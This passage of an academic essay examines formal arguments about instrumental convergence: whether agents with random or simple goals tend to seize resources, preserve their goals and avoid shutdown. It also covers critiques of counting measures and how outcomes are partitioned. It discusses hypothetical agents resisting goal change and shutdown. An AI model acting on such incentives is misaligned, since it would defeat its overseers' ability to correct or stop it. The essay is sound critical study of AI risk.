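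Another theorem covers agents that care somewhat about the region. Suppose the difference between the best and worst states of the region is worth 5 to the agent. It can achieve at most 20 elsewhere without the region's resources, but can achieve 28 with them. The gain of 8 is more than the agent could lose in the region, so every optimal strategy takes some resources. If the gain were 3, the theorem would not determine what the agent does.

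Both theorems prove that the agent takes something, but not how much. To show that it may take nearly everything, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible, though it may weight the 1s in some regions more than in others.

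Suppose the agent's home region contains 0, 0, 0 with a weight of 1, and another region contains 1, 0, 1 with a weight of 0. If the agent leaves the other region alone, it has to burn one of its own bits to flip another, and ends up with a single 1. If it burns all three of the other region's bits, it can turn all three of its own into 1s. In general, if the regions the agent cares about contain at least as many 0s as there are bits in the region it doesn't care about, it burns all of that region's bits or all but one.

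### Goals that escape the theorem

The most obvious exceptions are goals that give enough weight to the region itself. If the other region in this example had a weight of 2, the agent would burn one of its own bits to turn the other region's 0 into a 1. Thorstad argues that designers could give the human region a large weight so that the agent moves resources into it. He finds the result for indifferent agents plausible but not very novel, and gives the example that he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning.

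Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply in advance that a large weight may not be enough. It keeps the agent from stripping the region it cares about, but the agent still rearranges that region according to its own idea of a good state. In their model it fills the region with 1s, and the people who live there may want something else. The Bit Universe can't show how often the agent's idea would differ from what the inhabitants want, so they rely on the separate claim that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's.

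An agent also has no reason to take resources if it can't do better with them. If its home region already contained only 1s, burning the other region's bits would gain it nothing. Thorstad suggests giving agents bounded utility functions to make harmful trade-offs less attractive. But every utility function in this model already has a maximum, because each region has finitely many states. A bound helps only if the agent can reach it, or come close enough, without the other region's resources.

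Taking resources may also use up more than it yields, for instance if the region's inhabitants resist. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reject the argument some people make that powerful systems would leave humanity alone because there is so much more energy elsewhere, since the agent could use that energy and ours as well. Each square metre of land receives around 10^7 joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on it hold around 10^8 joules more on average. To show that the agent would leave this energy alone, one must show that taking it isn't worth the resources required.

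The theorems also don't cover agents that don't fully maximise, or goals whose value isn't a sum over regions. The model assigns value only to the final state, so it leaves out agents that care, for example, about how they obtained their resources. It represents the agent as separate from its world, which makes the agent's survival awkward to describe, and it can include other agents only if their responses are predictable.

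Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that "most agents" would have a strong incentive to take such resources. Their theorems don't establish this, because they include no measure of how common the goals they cover are. We can't simply use Tarsney's symmetry condition to supply one. Suppose there are two regions, each of which can be in state 0 or 1. An agent gives state 0 a value of 0 in both regions, and state 1 a value of 2 in the first region and 1 in the second. The four possible outcomes are then worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. A symmetric measure makes all 24 ways of assigning these values to the outcomes equally likely, but only 8 of them are sums of a value for each region. Under most of the others, how much the agent gains by changing one region depends on the state of the other, so no single number describes how much it cares about either.

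## Random desires and the few choices they favour

Tarsney's notions of power can't rank many of the choices an agent faces. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow uses a method that covers any decision. He samples an agent's desires at random from all possible desires and asks whether some acts become more likely than others. He finds that random desires favour three kinds of choice, and only one of them, preserving one's present desires, is on Bostrom's list of convergent values.

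An act passes Gallow's test if an agent with n acts to choose from picks it with probability above 1/n. In a choice among ten acts, one that the agent picks 11% of the time passes. This test is far easier to pass than one that requires "more likely than not", let alone Yudkowsky's 90%. That makes it useful to a sceptic, because a strategy that fails it also fails every stricter test.

### How Gallow samples desires

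Gallow's agent considers a finite number of possible worlds, each a complete way that things might turn out. Its desires give every world a number, so they are a utility function under another name, and it maximises expected utility. Gallow says that an agent's desires are "sampled randomly" if our probabilities for them meet four conditions:

- **Continuity.** No exact value has a positive probability. This rules out agents that value every world at exactly 0 or 1, and it gives ties between acts with different prospects a probability of zero.
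- **Equal expectations.** Every world has the same expected value, μ. This rules out any advance reason to think that the agent will like one world more than another, such as knowing what its designers trained it to do.
- **Symmetry around μ.** A world is as likely to be worth μ + x as μ − x. This rules out a population of agents that are hard to please, for whom most worlds are slightly worse than average and a rare few are far better.
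- **Independence.** Learning how much the agent values some worlds tells us nothing about how much it values the others. This rules out expecting an agent that loves a world with a million paperclips to love one with a million and one.

Tarsney requires neither of the last two conditions. But Gallow allows the values of some worlds to vary more widely than those of others, which Tarsney's symmetry condition forbids. For some results, Gallow adds the stronger assumption that every world's value follows the same normal distribution (a bell curve).

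Gallow also assumes that a world includes the act the agent chose, so no world can follow from two different acts. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π might then object to pausing its calculations to take people's atoms. On this assumption, every available act is the single best one for infinitely many desires. Gallow points out that this doesn't count against the convergence thesis, which is about how likely such desires are.

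### A single choice

Gallow proves that, for any two acts, random desires are exactly as likely to favour the first as the second. If we reflect each value in a set of desires around μ, so that μ + 3 becomes μ − 3, we reverse every preference between acts. By symmetry and independence, the reflected desires are exactly as likely as the originals. The result holds even if one act brings the agent a fortune and the other brings it nothing.

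In a one-off choice, no act can be best more than half the time, because an act must beat every rival to be best, and it beats any given rival only half the time. With two acts, each is best exactly half the time.

With three or more acts, the shares can differ. Suppose act A leads to one world for certain, while B and C each lead to one of four worlds with equal probability. A's expected utility is a single random value, while B's and C's are each an average of four, which tends to be closer to μ. A is therefore the best of the three acts more often than B or C, and also the worst more often. If the values follow the same normal distribution, A is best about 40% of the time, and B and C about 30% each. Gallow's example has three acts with different spreads, which the agent chooses 38%, 33% and 29% of the time.

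In general, if σ is the standard deviation of each world's value and P_A(W) is the probability of world W under act A, then

standard deviation of A's expected utility = σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²)

The square root is 1 when A leads to one world for certain and 1/2 when it leads to four equally likely worlds. Gallow says that an act "leaves less up to chance" when this quantity is higher, and proves that raising it makes the act more likely to be best.

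This first bias grows with the number of acts. If one act is certain and nine others each lead to four equally likely worlds, the agent picks the certain act about 24% of the time, more than twice the 10% it would get if all ten acts were equally likely to be picked. Gallow also proves that an agent with n acts picks each of them with probability at least 1/2^(n−1). With three acts that minimum is 25%, so each act has a probability between 25% and 50%.

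### Choices that lead to further choices

The second bias appears when an early choice affects which choices come later. In Gallow's example, an agent is offered a different prize each day and can either wait or take the prize and end the game. Suppose there are ten prizes and the agent must take the last one if it has refused the others. It has ten possible plans, one for each prize, and nine begin by waiting. If values follow the same normal distribution, the agent waits on the first day with probability 90%, as in the Off and On example with n = 9.

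Gallow gives no figure, but he calls the agent "incredibly likely" to wait. The size of the bias depends on the values of the different worlds varying by similar amounts. His four basic conditions also allow the value of the first prize to vary enormously while the other values hardly vary, and taking the first prize would then be best almost half the time.

Gallow treats two kinds of agent separately. A resolute agent chooses the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do at each later stage and treats those predictions as fixed. The two can choose differently if, for example, somebody has predicted the agent's choices and rewarded it in advance, because learning the prediction may change what the agent wants to do next. Gallow warns that the size of the bias may differ between them, but in the prize game both end up with the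 prize they value most.

The third bias favours keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. If it cares only about getting a or b and breaks ties with a coin toss, it keeps its desires with probability 3/4. The probability is the same in Tarsney's example, where an agent can take one guaranteed outcome or a choice of two.

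The agent may also care about whether its desires change. It then compares three worlds: keeping its desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. The agent keeps its desires if either of the first two is the best. Gallow shows that the probability of this is more than half, and that it is 2/3 if the three values have the same distribution. If the agent couldn't predict its new desires, and thought they would be equally likely to make it choose a or b, the probability would rise to about 70% for normally distributed values.

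The bias has the same source as the preference for waiting, because an agent that keeps its desires has two options it can judge by its present standards. Gallow expects the bias to appear in many other decisions, but not all. For example, an agent whose only goal is to press a particular button may press it even if doing so replaces that goal with another.

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author reject the idea that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. They argue that an agent that abandons its goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. Their objection doesn't affect Gallow's arithmetic, but it challenges how he uses it. His agent judges its whole future by the desires it has when it chooses, including the part in which it would no longer have those desires. Anyone who accepts that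 expected-utility maximisers do this will still get 2/3.

### Survival, resources and self-improvement

Gallow finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list (self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition), because none of them reliably leaves less to chance. If anything, he says, an agent that improves its own mind will find it harder to predict what it will do afterwards, and keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive may make the future less predictable than destroying it.

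The preference for later choices looks more promising, since a dead agent makes no choices. Gallow replies with a game of Russian roulette. At each stage the agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round. Each round carries a one-in-six chance of death, and an agent that survives faces the same choice again. He says a resolute agent will be much more likely to play at the first stage than to take the safe option.

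We can check this in a version with at most two rounds and normally distributed values. Of the agent's three plans, taking the safe option immediately is best about 36% of the time, playing once and then stopping 33%, and playing twice 31%. The safe plan is the most likely to be best because it leaves the least to chance, but the other two both begin with a round of roulette, so the agent plays about 64% of the time. Gallow adds that a sophisticated agent is more likely than a resolute one to take the safe option, but in this version they act alike, because nothing in the game changes the agent's desires or rewards it for being predictable.

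These agents don't mind the danger, because Gallow's conditions give worlds in which they die the same expected value as worlds in which they live. Survival matters to them only for the choices it leaves them, and in this game the safe option leaves none. The example shows that a preference for more choices is different from a preference for survival. It is little evidence of how often the two favour different options, and outside such games staying alive usually leaves an agent more choices.

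Some people told Gallow that a superintelligence would acquire resources and technology because doing so would cost it little. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so a claim about low costs is a claim about the agent's desires. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology if doing so would delay the milk.

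### What the independence condition does

When Gallow published an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, for comment, one commenter objected that none of its examples included anything like acquiring technology or resources. Gallow replied that he wanted to prove things about every decision, and that random desires are as likely to favour any one complete plan as any other.

The commenter accepted this but denied that it settles the matter. A plan that improves the agent's technology and then uses it in a particular way may be better than a plan that never improves it only half the time. Yet nearly every agent's best plan could still begin with improving the technology, because different agents would then use it differently.

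A small example shows that this is possible. An agent has two days to move a weight up or down. On the first day it can push the weight up by one metre, push it down by one metre, or build a lever. On the second day it pushes the weight up or down, by ten metres if it has the lever and by one metre if it doesn't. Two of the six possible plans begin with building the lever.

If the values of the worlds these plans lead to are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, each plan has a 1/6 chance of being best. The agent then builds the lever with probability 1/3, which is its even share. Making the lever stronger doesn't change this probability.

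Suppose instead that a world's value is a random constant plus a random slope multiplied by the weight's final height. The constant and the slope are independent and normally distributed around zero. An agent with a positive slope wants the weight as high as possible, and one with a negative slope wants it as low as possible. Both build the lever, so the probability of building it rises from 1/3 to 1. Given two plans that end at different heights, each still beats the other exactly half the time, because positive and negative slopes are equally likely. This way of sampling desires meets Gallow's first three conditions and violates only independence.

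So Gallow's sampling method partly explains the absence of a bias towards technology. A lever helps an agent only if its desires treat heights in some orderly way, and independent sampling removes that order. The straight-line desires are the opposite extreme. An agent that wanted the weight exactly two metres up would have no use for the lever, and a measure that included many such desires would give a figure below 1.

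Two other commenters thought that independence is strongly violated in practice, because agents tend to value similar worlds similarly. One of them suggested using random functions whose values at neighbouring points are related. The preference for leaving less to chance would then be weaker, since it comes from averaging unrelated values. If all the worlds an act might lead to had nearly the same value, spreading probability among them would make little difference. The preference for keeping one's desires is more robust, since it was present both when the agent didn't care whether its desires changed and when the values of the changed and unchanged worlds were unrelated.

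Gallow and Yudkowsky also disagree over which goals to count. Gallow samples the value of each outcome independently, which produces the kind of function, with unrelated values for every outcome, that Yudkowsky excludes as impossible to work towards. They can therefore disagree about what "most goals" favour without either making a mistake in reasoning.

Gallow chose the most natural distribution he could think of, given the claim that intelligence is compatible with any desires. In the discussion, he asked anyone who disliked it to say which distribution the convergence thesis assumes. That is a fair demand, but assuming independence goes beyond the ignorance that Tarsney tries to express, because it amounts to being certain that the agent's values follow no pattern.

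Gallow was less confident about plans for seeking power than his paper's title might suggest. He told the same commenter that two biases work against each other. There are more plans that begin by gaining power, which makes such a beginning more likely, but these plans leave more to chance, which makes each of them less likely. He had no idea which bias would be stronger. In the two-round roulette game the first is stronger, but this isn't guaranteed in other cases.

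### From biases to catastrophe

Gallow challenges Bostrom's suggestion that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. He grants, for the sake of argument, that such a system would have desires and that we should treat them as random, but he argues that the biases he found support the suggestion weakly at best.

His general reason is that an outcome can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. Someone asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people like round numbers, but will probably say neither. Similarly, random desires might make exterminating humanity somewhat more likely than gardening but still very unlikely.

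He also doubts that the biases point towards extermination. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to remove them would depend on how they responded, so it could leave more to chance than ignoring them would. People might threaten an agent's future choices, but other deliberating agents also force decisions on it, so a future without them might contain fewer choices. An agent that wants to keep its desires has a reason to resist people who would change them, but those people might also be useful for satisfying its desires, depending on what they are.

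The argument depends more on these doubts than on the size of the biases. In the prize game the agent waits nine times in ten, and it would wait even more often if there were more prizes. If exterminating people compared to sparing them as waiting compares to taking the first prize, random desires would overwhelmingly favour extermination. Gallow shows that nobody has established such a resemblance, but he does not show that there is none.

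Gallow goes further when he calls the convergence thesis "mostly false", because for most items on Bostrom's list there are decisions in which an agent with random desires is no more likely to pursue them than not. But Bostrom claims only that these items are useful in a wide range of situations, which allows for exceptions. To test that claim, we would need a measure over decisions as well as desires, and Gallow says he knows of no natural one. Tarsney accordingly reads the paper as finding a lack of support for convergent power-seeking, rather than as a comprehensive case against it.

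Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *Philosophy of AI*, also limit the result, saying it holds at least if we are totally ignorant of AI systems' goals. They are sympathetic to a related doubt about how far power-seeking would go. A state may seek power without obliterating its competitors, since it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. Thorstad treats the extent of power-seeking as a separate step in the argument. Even if many agents would pursue power, one must still show that they would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

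*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the problem of sampling. It treats people's ability to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal, and derives the direction of the resulting incentive from premises about the agent's persistence, without using a distribution over goals. It concedes to Gallow that a direction without a magnitude gives "an incentive, not a prediction". The premises also have to exclude some goals, because an agent could want people to override it, in which case their ability to do so would not be a disadvantage.

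## How the answer depends on what goals are about and how outcomes are divided

Gallow, Tarsney and Turner weight goals in different ways, but each starts from a list of distinct worlds, outcomes or states. Their mathematics doesn't determine how finely to divide the possibilities, and treating outcomes alike means something different under each division.

### Splitting Off into several outcomes

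In the Off and On example, Off led to a single outcome, while On let the agent choose freely among n others. Suppose the agent is a robot that can shut down in any of m postures, and we count each posture as a separate outcome. There are now n + m outcomes. Under the same two conditions as before, each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so

P(On is best) = n/(n + m)

With nine outcomes under On and one under Off, On is still best for 90% of goals. With nine under each, the figure is 50%, and with nine under On and 81 postures under Off, it is 10%. The robot and its switch are the same in all three cases. Merging the nine outcomes under On into one, "the robot stays on", would also bring the original 90% down to 50%.

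This formula applies only if the agent can choose its posture. If chance decides, Off is worth the average of the m utilities. With nine outcomes on each side and utilities drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, On is best more than 99% of the time. So describing shutdown in more detail can lower On's share if the agent chooses the details, or raise it if chance does.

Under any measure that meets Tarsney's conditions, an agent is exactly as likely to care about the difference between two postures as about the difference between any other two outcomes on the list. We therefore can't list all the postures and add that agents don't care about them. If two postures were certain to have equal utility, the measure's symmetry would require every other pair of outcomes to be certain to have equal utility too, and the agent would have no preferences.

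Some of Tarsney's results don't rely on symmetry, but they still depend on how outcomes are divided. Survival gives an agent more power by inclusion only if a surviving agent can reach the same outcome as a destroyed one by doing nothing. If outcomes were described finely enough to record whether the idle agent still exists, these two outcomes would differ. Neither option's set of outcomes would then include the other's, so inclusion wouldn't rank the options. Gallow divides worlds at least this finely, because each of his worlds includes the act that led to it.

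Philosophers of probability call this kind of difficulty the partition problem. It affects the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no relevant evidence should give every possibility the same probability. In a well-known example published in 1889, the mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a straight line drawn at random across a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The answer depends on how the possibilities are divided. It is 1/3 if every pair of endpoints on the circle is equally likely, but 1/2 if every distance between the line and the centre is equally likely.

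Bertrand's question has a definite answer once we specify how to draw the line. If we pick the endpoints by spinning a pointer twice, the line will be long about a third of the time. Similarly, anyone who wants a definite figure for the share of goals that a strategy serves needs a reason to prefer one list of outcomes to another.

### Dreamland

The permutation theorems count reshuffles instead of assigning probabilities, but they also depend on a list of states. Thorstad uses this to construct a counterexample. He replaces the single shutdown state in the eight-state environment with a network of states called Dreamland. Once inside, the agent can move from any Dreamland state to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

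If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent can do in either room. Three states are enough if the agent can also stay in any of them. The state the agent enters first matches R-door, and the other two match R-up and R-down. The theorem then implies that, for most distributions over reward functions and at every discount rate, entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as going right.

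A larger Dreamland can be better than every alternative for most reward functions. Suppose it has 36 states, the agent cares only about its average reward, and each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Outside Dreamland, the agent does at least as well as the best of three rewards, because there are three states where it can stay. It does no better than the best of four, because the two rooms have only four inner states. The probability that Dreamland is best is therefore between 36/40 and 36/39, or 90% to 92%, compared with 24% for the original shutdown state.

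Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. They can accept that most artificial agents would enter Dreamland and stay there. But then developers could easily remove the danger by teaching their systems about Dreamland, since agents that can't be persuaded to shut down could still be persuaded to go there. He says an argument for existential risk needs a threat that people can't easily fix.

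Alternatively, they can say that a sophisticated agent would see through the trick, because the states in Dreamland are so similar that it would value them all about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer but points out that it abandons the counting argument. If an agent treats a large network of states much like a single shutdown state, then we can infer little about whether it will avoid shutdown from the fact that a model represents shutdown as one state.

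### Letting the agent's design fix the list

The best available reply comes from Turner, who answers a similar objection in *MDPs are not subjective* (MDPs are Markov decision processes). Several people had told him that his results depend on arbitrary modelling choices. In Pac-Man, for example, the screen after a ghost catches the player could be modelled as a million different states that look the same. Dying would then lead to the larger set of options, so it would be the better choice under most reward functions.

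Turner says he used to accept this objection but now thinks it is wrong. Developers choose what a learning system receives as input and what actions it can output. These choices and the way the environment responds determine the list of states. If Pac-Man's input is the game screen, there is one state for each possible screen. Saying that the ghost's victory is really "5 googolplex" states is therefore a false factual claim about the system's inputs.

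Turner also accepts that if the system really could receive that many different inputs after dying, and reward functions could assign them different rewards, optimal policies would tend to make the system die immediately. Dreamland is a case like this, because Thorstad adds new states to the environment instead of redescribing an old one. Turner's position therefore commits him to accepting that most reward functions over the enlarged environment favour Dreamland.

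This doesn't make Dreamland a practical safety measure. Dreamland is the better choice under most reward functions because they assign different values to its many states, and at least one of those values is likely to be very high. A developer who rewards a robot for making paperclips would give every sheep-counting state a reward of zero, so the robot would have no reason to go there. But this defence relies on what the robot is rewarded for and where it can get it, and the same reasoning explains why the robot would avoid shutdown, without counting any permutations.

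One critic told Turner that his reply only moves the subjective choice to the design of the system. A designer could give Pac-Man just three states: the start, being caught by the ghost, and living happily ever after. Going right would then lead to no more options than going left. Turner agreed that no single design is correct. He said that to predict what agents will do, we should start with how the environment works, then ask what kinds of systems people will build, and then which reward functions they will give each kind.

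That is a reasonable way to settle the list for a particular system. It is less useful for claims about possible goals in general, because different systems divide the same world differently. The resulting list can also contain distinctions that nobody cares about. For a robot whose input is a camera image, a change in one pixel produces a new state, and under the theorem that difference counts as much as the difference between a finished task and a ruined one.

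In some settings, such as chess, the rules fix the list of outcomes in advance, and counting positions does predict something useful. Chess programs usually look several moves ahead and score each resulting position using knowledge of the game. The computer-chess researchers Beal and Smith tested programs that assigned the scores at random, and found that versions that looked further ahead consistently beat those that didn't. The highest random score is more likely to turn up in a larger set of positions, so the versions that looked further ahead tended to choose moves that left their pieces with more legal moves later on, which is also an advantage in ordinary chess.

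### Values for images, and values for actions

The goals discussed so far assign values to states or final outcomes, but an agent might instead care about a history, the full sequence of what happens. Turner and colleagues did not cover such goals in 2021, because their agents add up separate rewards for each state. Turner later concluded that the permutation argument does not depend on Markov decision processes. It applies whenever an agent chooses among finitely many lotteries and maximises expected utility. The published version by Turner and Tadepalli covers agents that can't observe their whole environment. Tarsney's framework could also cover goals about histories if we treated each path through his decision trees as a separate outcome.

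Turner compares different kinds of goals using an agent that looks at a black-and-white image. At each of 50 steps, it chooses one pixel to flip. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", meaning its later moves don't change the image. Any other first move leaves it in full control.

Suppose the image has four pixels. If the agent dies, it will see one sequence of images. If it starts by flipping any other pixel, 49 free choices remain, so there are 4^49 possible sequences, or about 3 × 10^29. A random utility function over sequences will almost certainly rank at least one of these above the sequence that follows death. With an image of 100 by 100 pixels, death still leads to one sequence, while flipping the second pixel leaves 10^196 available. In every orbit, at least 10^196 times as many permutations strictly favour flipping the second pixel as strictly favour dying.

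Now suppose utility also depends on the agent's actions. Dying no longer reduces the number of histories, because the agent can still choose a pixel at each step even though the image stays fixed, and each sequence of choices counts as a different history. Each of the four first moves therefore leads to 4^49 histories. If every history gets an independent random value from the same continuous distribution, the best history is equally likely to follow any of the four moves, so dying on the first move is best with probability 1/4.

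The permutation argument gives the same result. For any two first moves, we can pair each history that follows one with a history that follows the other. Swapping the values within each pair reverses any strict preference between the two moves, so neither can be strictly better for most goals in any orbit. Turner says that optimal behaviour for such goals would tend to look like random twitching.

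The table compares the three kinds of goals for the four-pixel image, with independent random values in each case. The first row describes an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, so only its final image matters.

| What receives a value | Possibilities after dying | Possibilities after another first move | How often dying is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final image, including whether the agent is alive | 1 | 8 | 1/9 |
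| The sequence of images | 1 | about 3 × 10^29 | about 1 in 10^30 |
| The sequence of images and actions | about 3 × 10^29 | about 3 × 10^29 | 1/4 |

(Turner gives 16 final images for a surviving agent. But each step flips exactly one pixel, so the number of white pixels at the end is always even or always odd, depending on the starting image. Only half of the 16 can occur.)

Turner describes convergence as moderate for goals about states, strong for goals about sequences of observations and nonexistent for goals about sequences of actions and observations. Adding detail about the observed images strengthens the case for survival because dying removes almost all of the extra possibilities, but adding detail about actions removes that advantage because, in this model, the agent has the same choice of actions after dying.

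This last result assumes that a dead agent keeps choosing actions, and that its goal still assigns value to them, even though they no longer affect the image. This might describe a robot locked in a box, but a robot that has been taken apart makes no choices. If the history ended when the agent died, dying would lead to only one history, and survival would be favoured as strongly as in the second row. Assigning random values to complete histories removes the bias only when each first move leads to the same number of histories.

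A goal about observations alone can still distinguish every sequence of actions if each observation includes a record of the agent's last action. Turner notes that the same is true in a fully observable world whose dynamics can run backwards, because each sequence of actions then leads to its own state, and that state is a complete record of what the agent did.

One of Turner's critics used this to challenge the whole approach. *MDPs are not subjective* quotes the critic's example of a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog's contents, different sequences of actions always lead to different states, and every state has the same POWER when rewards are independent. The critic found it absurd that such a trivial addition to the world could make instrumental convergence disappear.

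Turner accepted the calculation but answered that the original goals don't depend on the log, so they still give the agent reason to avoid shutdown after it is added. Convergence disappears only if we draw new goals at random over the enlarged set of states, because most of these goals depend on what the log contains. He also said that an action log differs from other small objects, such as a security camera, because the log would record the agent's choices even after the agent is destroyed, whereas a destroyed agent can no longer affect what the camera records.

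His answer seems right, but it assumes something about which goals should count. If the relevant goals are the ones that ignore the log, the reason must be something other than symmetry among states.

### Ngo, Turner and the appeal to simple goals

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a related doubt in an online discussion with Turner. Ngo had heard people argue that "most" utility functions lead to strong instrumental goals, and he pointed out that this depends on how one counts the functions. He also offered an intuition against this argument, though he didn't expect it to persuade many of the people who make it.

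Suppose a simple agent takes a significant share of its actions at random. If we describe it as maximising some simple utility function, one of its random actions will sooner or later conflict with our description. A function that fits everything the agent does has to account for each random action separately, so it becomes more complicated the longer the agent runs. We can therefore describe some very simple agents as utility maximisers only by using enormously complicated functions.

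When goals are about whole histories, any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. In his interview on AXRP (2021), Turner mentions a function that gives 1 to the history of the universe as it actually turns out and 0 to every other history. Humanity maximises this function by definition. Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors on the 2021 paper, constructs similar functions for a robot that constantly twitches and for an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". These examples show only that such functions exist, and whether they outnumber the others depends on the measure.

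Turner shared Ngo's intuition that sampling uniformly from all utility functions over universe-histories might not lead to instrumental convergence. But he argued that most *reward* functions do lead to it, because they have more structure. A reward function usually adds up rewards over time, and it depends on what the agent observes, not on the exact history of the universe. An agent that has found a way to earn such rewards can often reuse it in many situations, so it has a reason to keep itself safe and continue.

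Turner also told the critic who proposed the action log that the goals people might want to give an agent are generally very structured, not randomly selected preferences over action histories. He suggested that a measure favouring short programs might capture this structure, and told Ngo that power-seeking functions "might have most of the measure". This is close to Yudkowsky's approach, and Turner presented it as a possibility, not a proven result.

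The suggestion helps with the problem of how outcomes are divided. A short program that counts paperclips doesn't mention the robot's posture, the blog or the sheep, so it gives the same value to outcomes that differ only in those ways. A program that gives each posture its own unrelated value has to be longer. So splitting Off into more outcomes doesn't automatically add weight to goals that favour Off, whereas under a symmetric measure it does.

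But the large majorities from the permutation theorems don't carry over to this measure. Shah suggested that they might, because a reshuffled version of a simple goal is only slightly more complicated than the original. He withdrew the suggestion after another participant pointed out a problem.

Suppose that a utility function U favours dying, and that n reshuffled versions of it favour survival. We can write a program for any of these versions by starting with the program for U, adding c bits that describe the environment and how to reshuffle values in it, and then specifying which of the n reshuffles to use. That last step takes about log₂ n bits. Each extra bit halves a function's weight, so the argument guarantees only that

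combined weight of the n versions ≥ n × weight(U) × 2^(−log₂ n − c) = weight(U) × 2^(−c)

The factor of n has cancelled out. In the larger image example, n is 10^196, but specifying one of the reshuffles takes about 651 bits, which divides its weight by about 10^196. The participant thought that c would be far more than 100 bits even for a very simple environment. Even at 100 bits, the versions favouring survival are guaranteed only 1/10^30 of the weight of U, which is almost useless as a bound. Some of those versions may have much shorter programs, so survival could still be favoured by a wide margin, but counting permutations no longer proves that it is.

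Simplicity also doesn't determine what a goal is about. "Flip the first pixel at every step" is a very short goal, and an agent with this goal dies on its first move. In a later discussion, Turner considered functions that give 1 to every history in which the agent takes a certain action at a certain step, and 0 to all others. There is a reasonably short function of this kind for every action and every step. He concluded that favouring simple functions would change the figures for goals about actions and observations, but would not produce a general tendency towards one kind of behaviour.

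A participant in the exchange with Ngo traced the disagreement to whether a utility function must assign value to consequences or may assign it to any proposition, including propositions about how the agent behaves. A goal such as "commit as few sins as possible" is hard to express as a list of desirable consequences, but fairly easy to state if the function can refer to the agent's conduct. He preferred to exclude functions that refer to conduct, because he thought the purpose of a utility function is to explain actions by the desirability of their expected results.

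That definition is defensible, and it makes convergence more plausible by excluding many goals that would not produce it. Turner's defence thus requires goals to be fairly simple and to concern what happens in the world, or what the agent sees of it, more than the agent's own actions. Neither restriction follows from symmetry. Symmetry still gives the argument some support when a system's designers have fixed the list of states and we know nothing about the system's goal. In other cases, the argument depends mainly on what simple goals have in common.

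Even with a simple goal about images, staying alive isn't always the best strategy. Suppose the four-pixel image starts all black. An agent that wants to see as many white pixels as possible over the 50 steps should stay alive, because dying leaves it with a single white pixel. An agent that wants to see as few changes as possible should die immediately, because the image then changes only once. Both goals can be stated in a few words. To say which kind has more weight, we would have to compare the lengths of a great many programs for such goals, and neither Turner nor Yudkowsky has done so.

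## How the answer depends on the language in which goals are written

Weighting goals by program length avoids having to treat every outcome on a list alike, but a program's length depends on the language it is written in. If a goal takes 100 bits in one language and 300 in another, its weight is about 10^60 times smaller in the second. Yudkowsky's definition in Arbital specifies only "some simple programming language".

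### Counting programs and weighting them by length

Yudkowsky's two versions of the measure, the plain count of programs and the 2^(-K(U)) weighting, can give very different results even within one language. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible strings, so about half of all strings between 20 and 1000 bits long have exactly 1000 bits, and about 99.9% have at least 991. Only about one in 10^271 has 100 bits or fewer.

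If every program computed a different function, almost all the goals in a plain count would need nearly 1000 bits to state. Wanting metal pipes in one exact arrangement would count as much as wanting paperclips, and there would be far more goals like the pipe arrangement. The count would lose the preference for short descriptions that was the reason for measuring goals by their programs.

Padding can restore that preference. Many languages let a programmer add text that has no effect, as Python does with anything that follows a # sign on a line. Suppose a language let any string of bits follow a complete program. There would then be 2^900 ways to extend a 100-bit program to 1000 bits, and every extended version would compute the same function. In general, among strings of n bits, the versions of a k-bit program have a share of

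2^(n − k) / 2^n = 2^(−k)

The other version of the measure gives this weight to a k-bit program. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller derives the same result for programs that print strings. An output's total share also includes longer programs that produce it independently, but in a universal language (one that can run any program), these raise the total by at most a constant factor. The result also covers utility functions over a finite list of outcomes, since we can write such a function as a string.

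Padding also shows why the weights sum to at most one, which *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* derives from Kraft's inequality. If neither of two programs is the start of the other, no string can start with both, so their shares of the strings don't overlap.

The two versions nearly agree only if we count programs. If we count each distinct function once, the 2^900 padded copies count as one goal, and goals whose shortest programs are long again outnumber the rest. Yudkowsky's threshold refers to 90% of the "utility functions" in the filtered set, which could mean programs or distinct functions.

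### How much a change of language can matter

A Lisp interpreter written in Python is a Python program that reads and runs Lisp programs. Any goal written in Lisp can therefore be written in Python as the interpreter followed by the Lisp program. If the interpreter takes c bits, the goal's shortest Python program is at most c bits longer than its shortest Lisp program. A Python interpreter written in Lisp gives a similar limit in the other direction.

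The invariance theorem generalises this. For any two suitable universal languages, L and M, there is a constant c such that, for every utility function U,

|K_L(U) − K_M(U)| ≤ c

so the weights 2^(−K(U)) in the two languages differ by a factor of at most 2^c.

Some universal languages are unsuitable. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of a machine that reads a program as a row of 1s whose length encodes the program's number. This machine can compute anything computable, but no constant limits how much longer its programs are than those for an ordinary universal machine.

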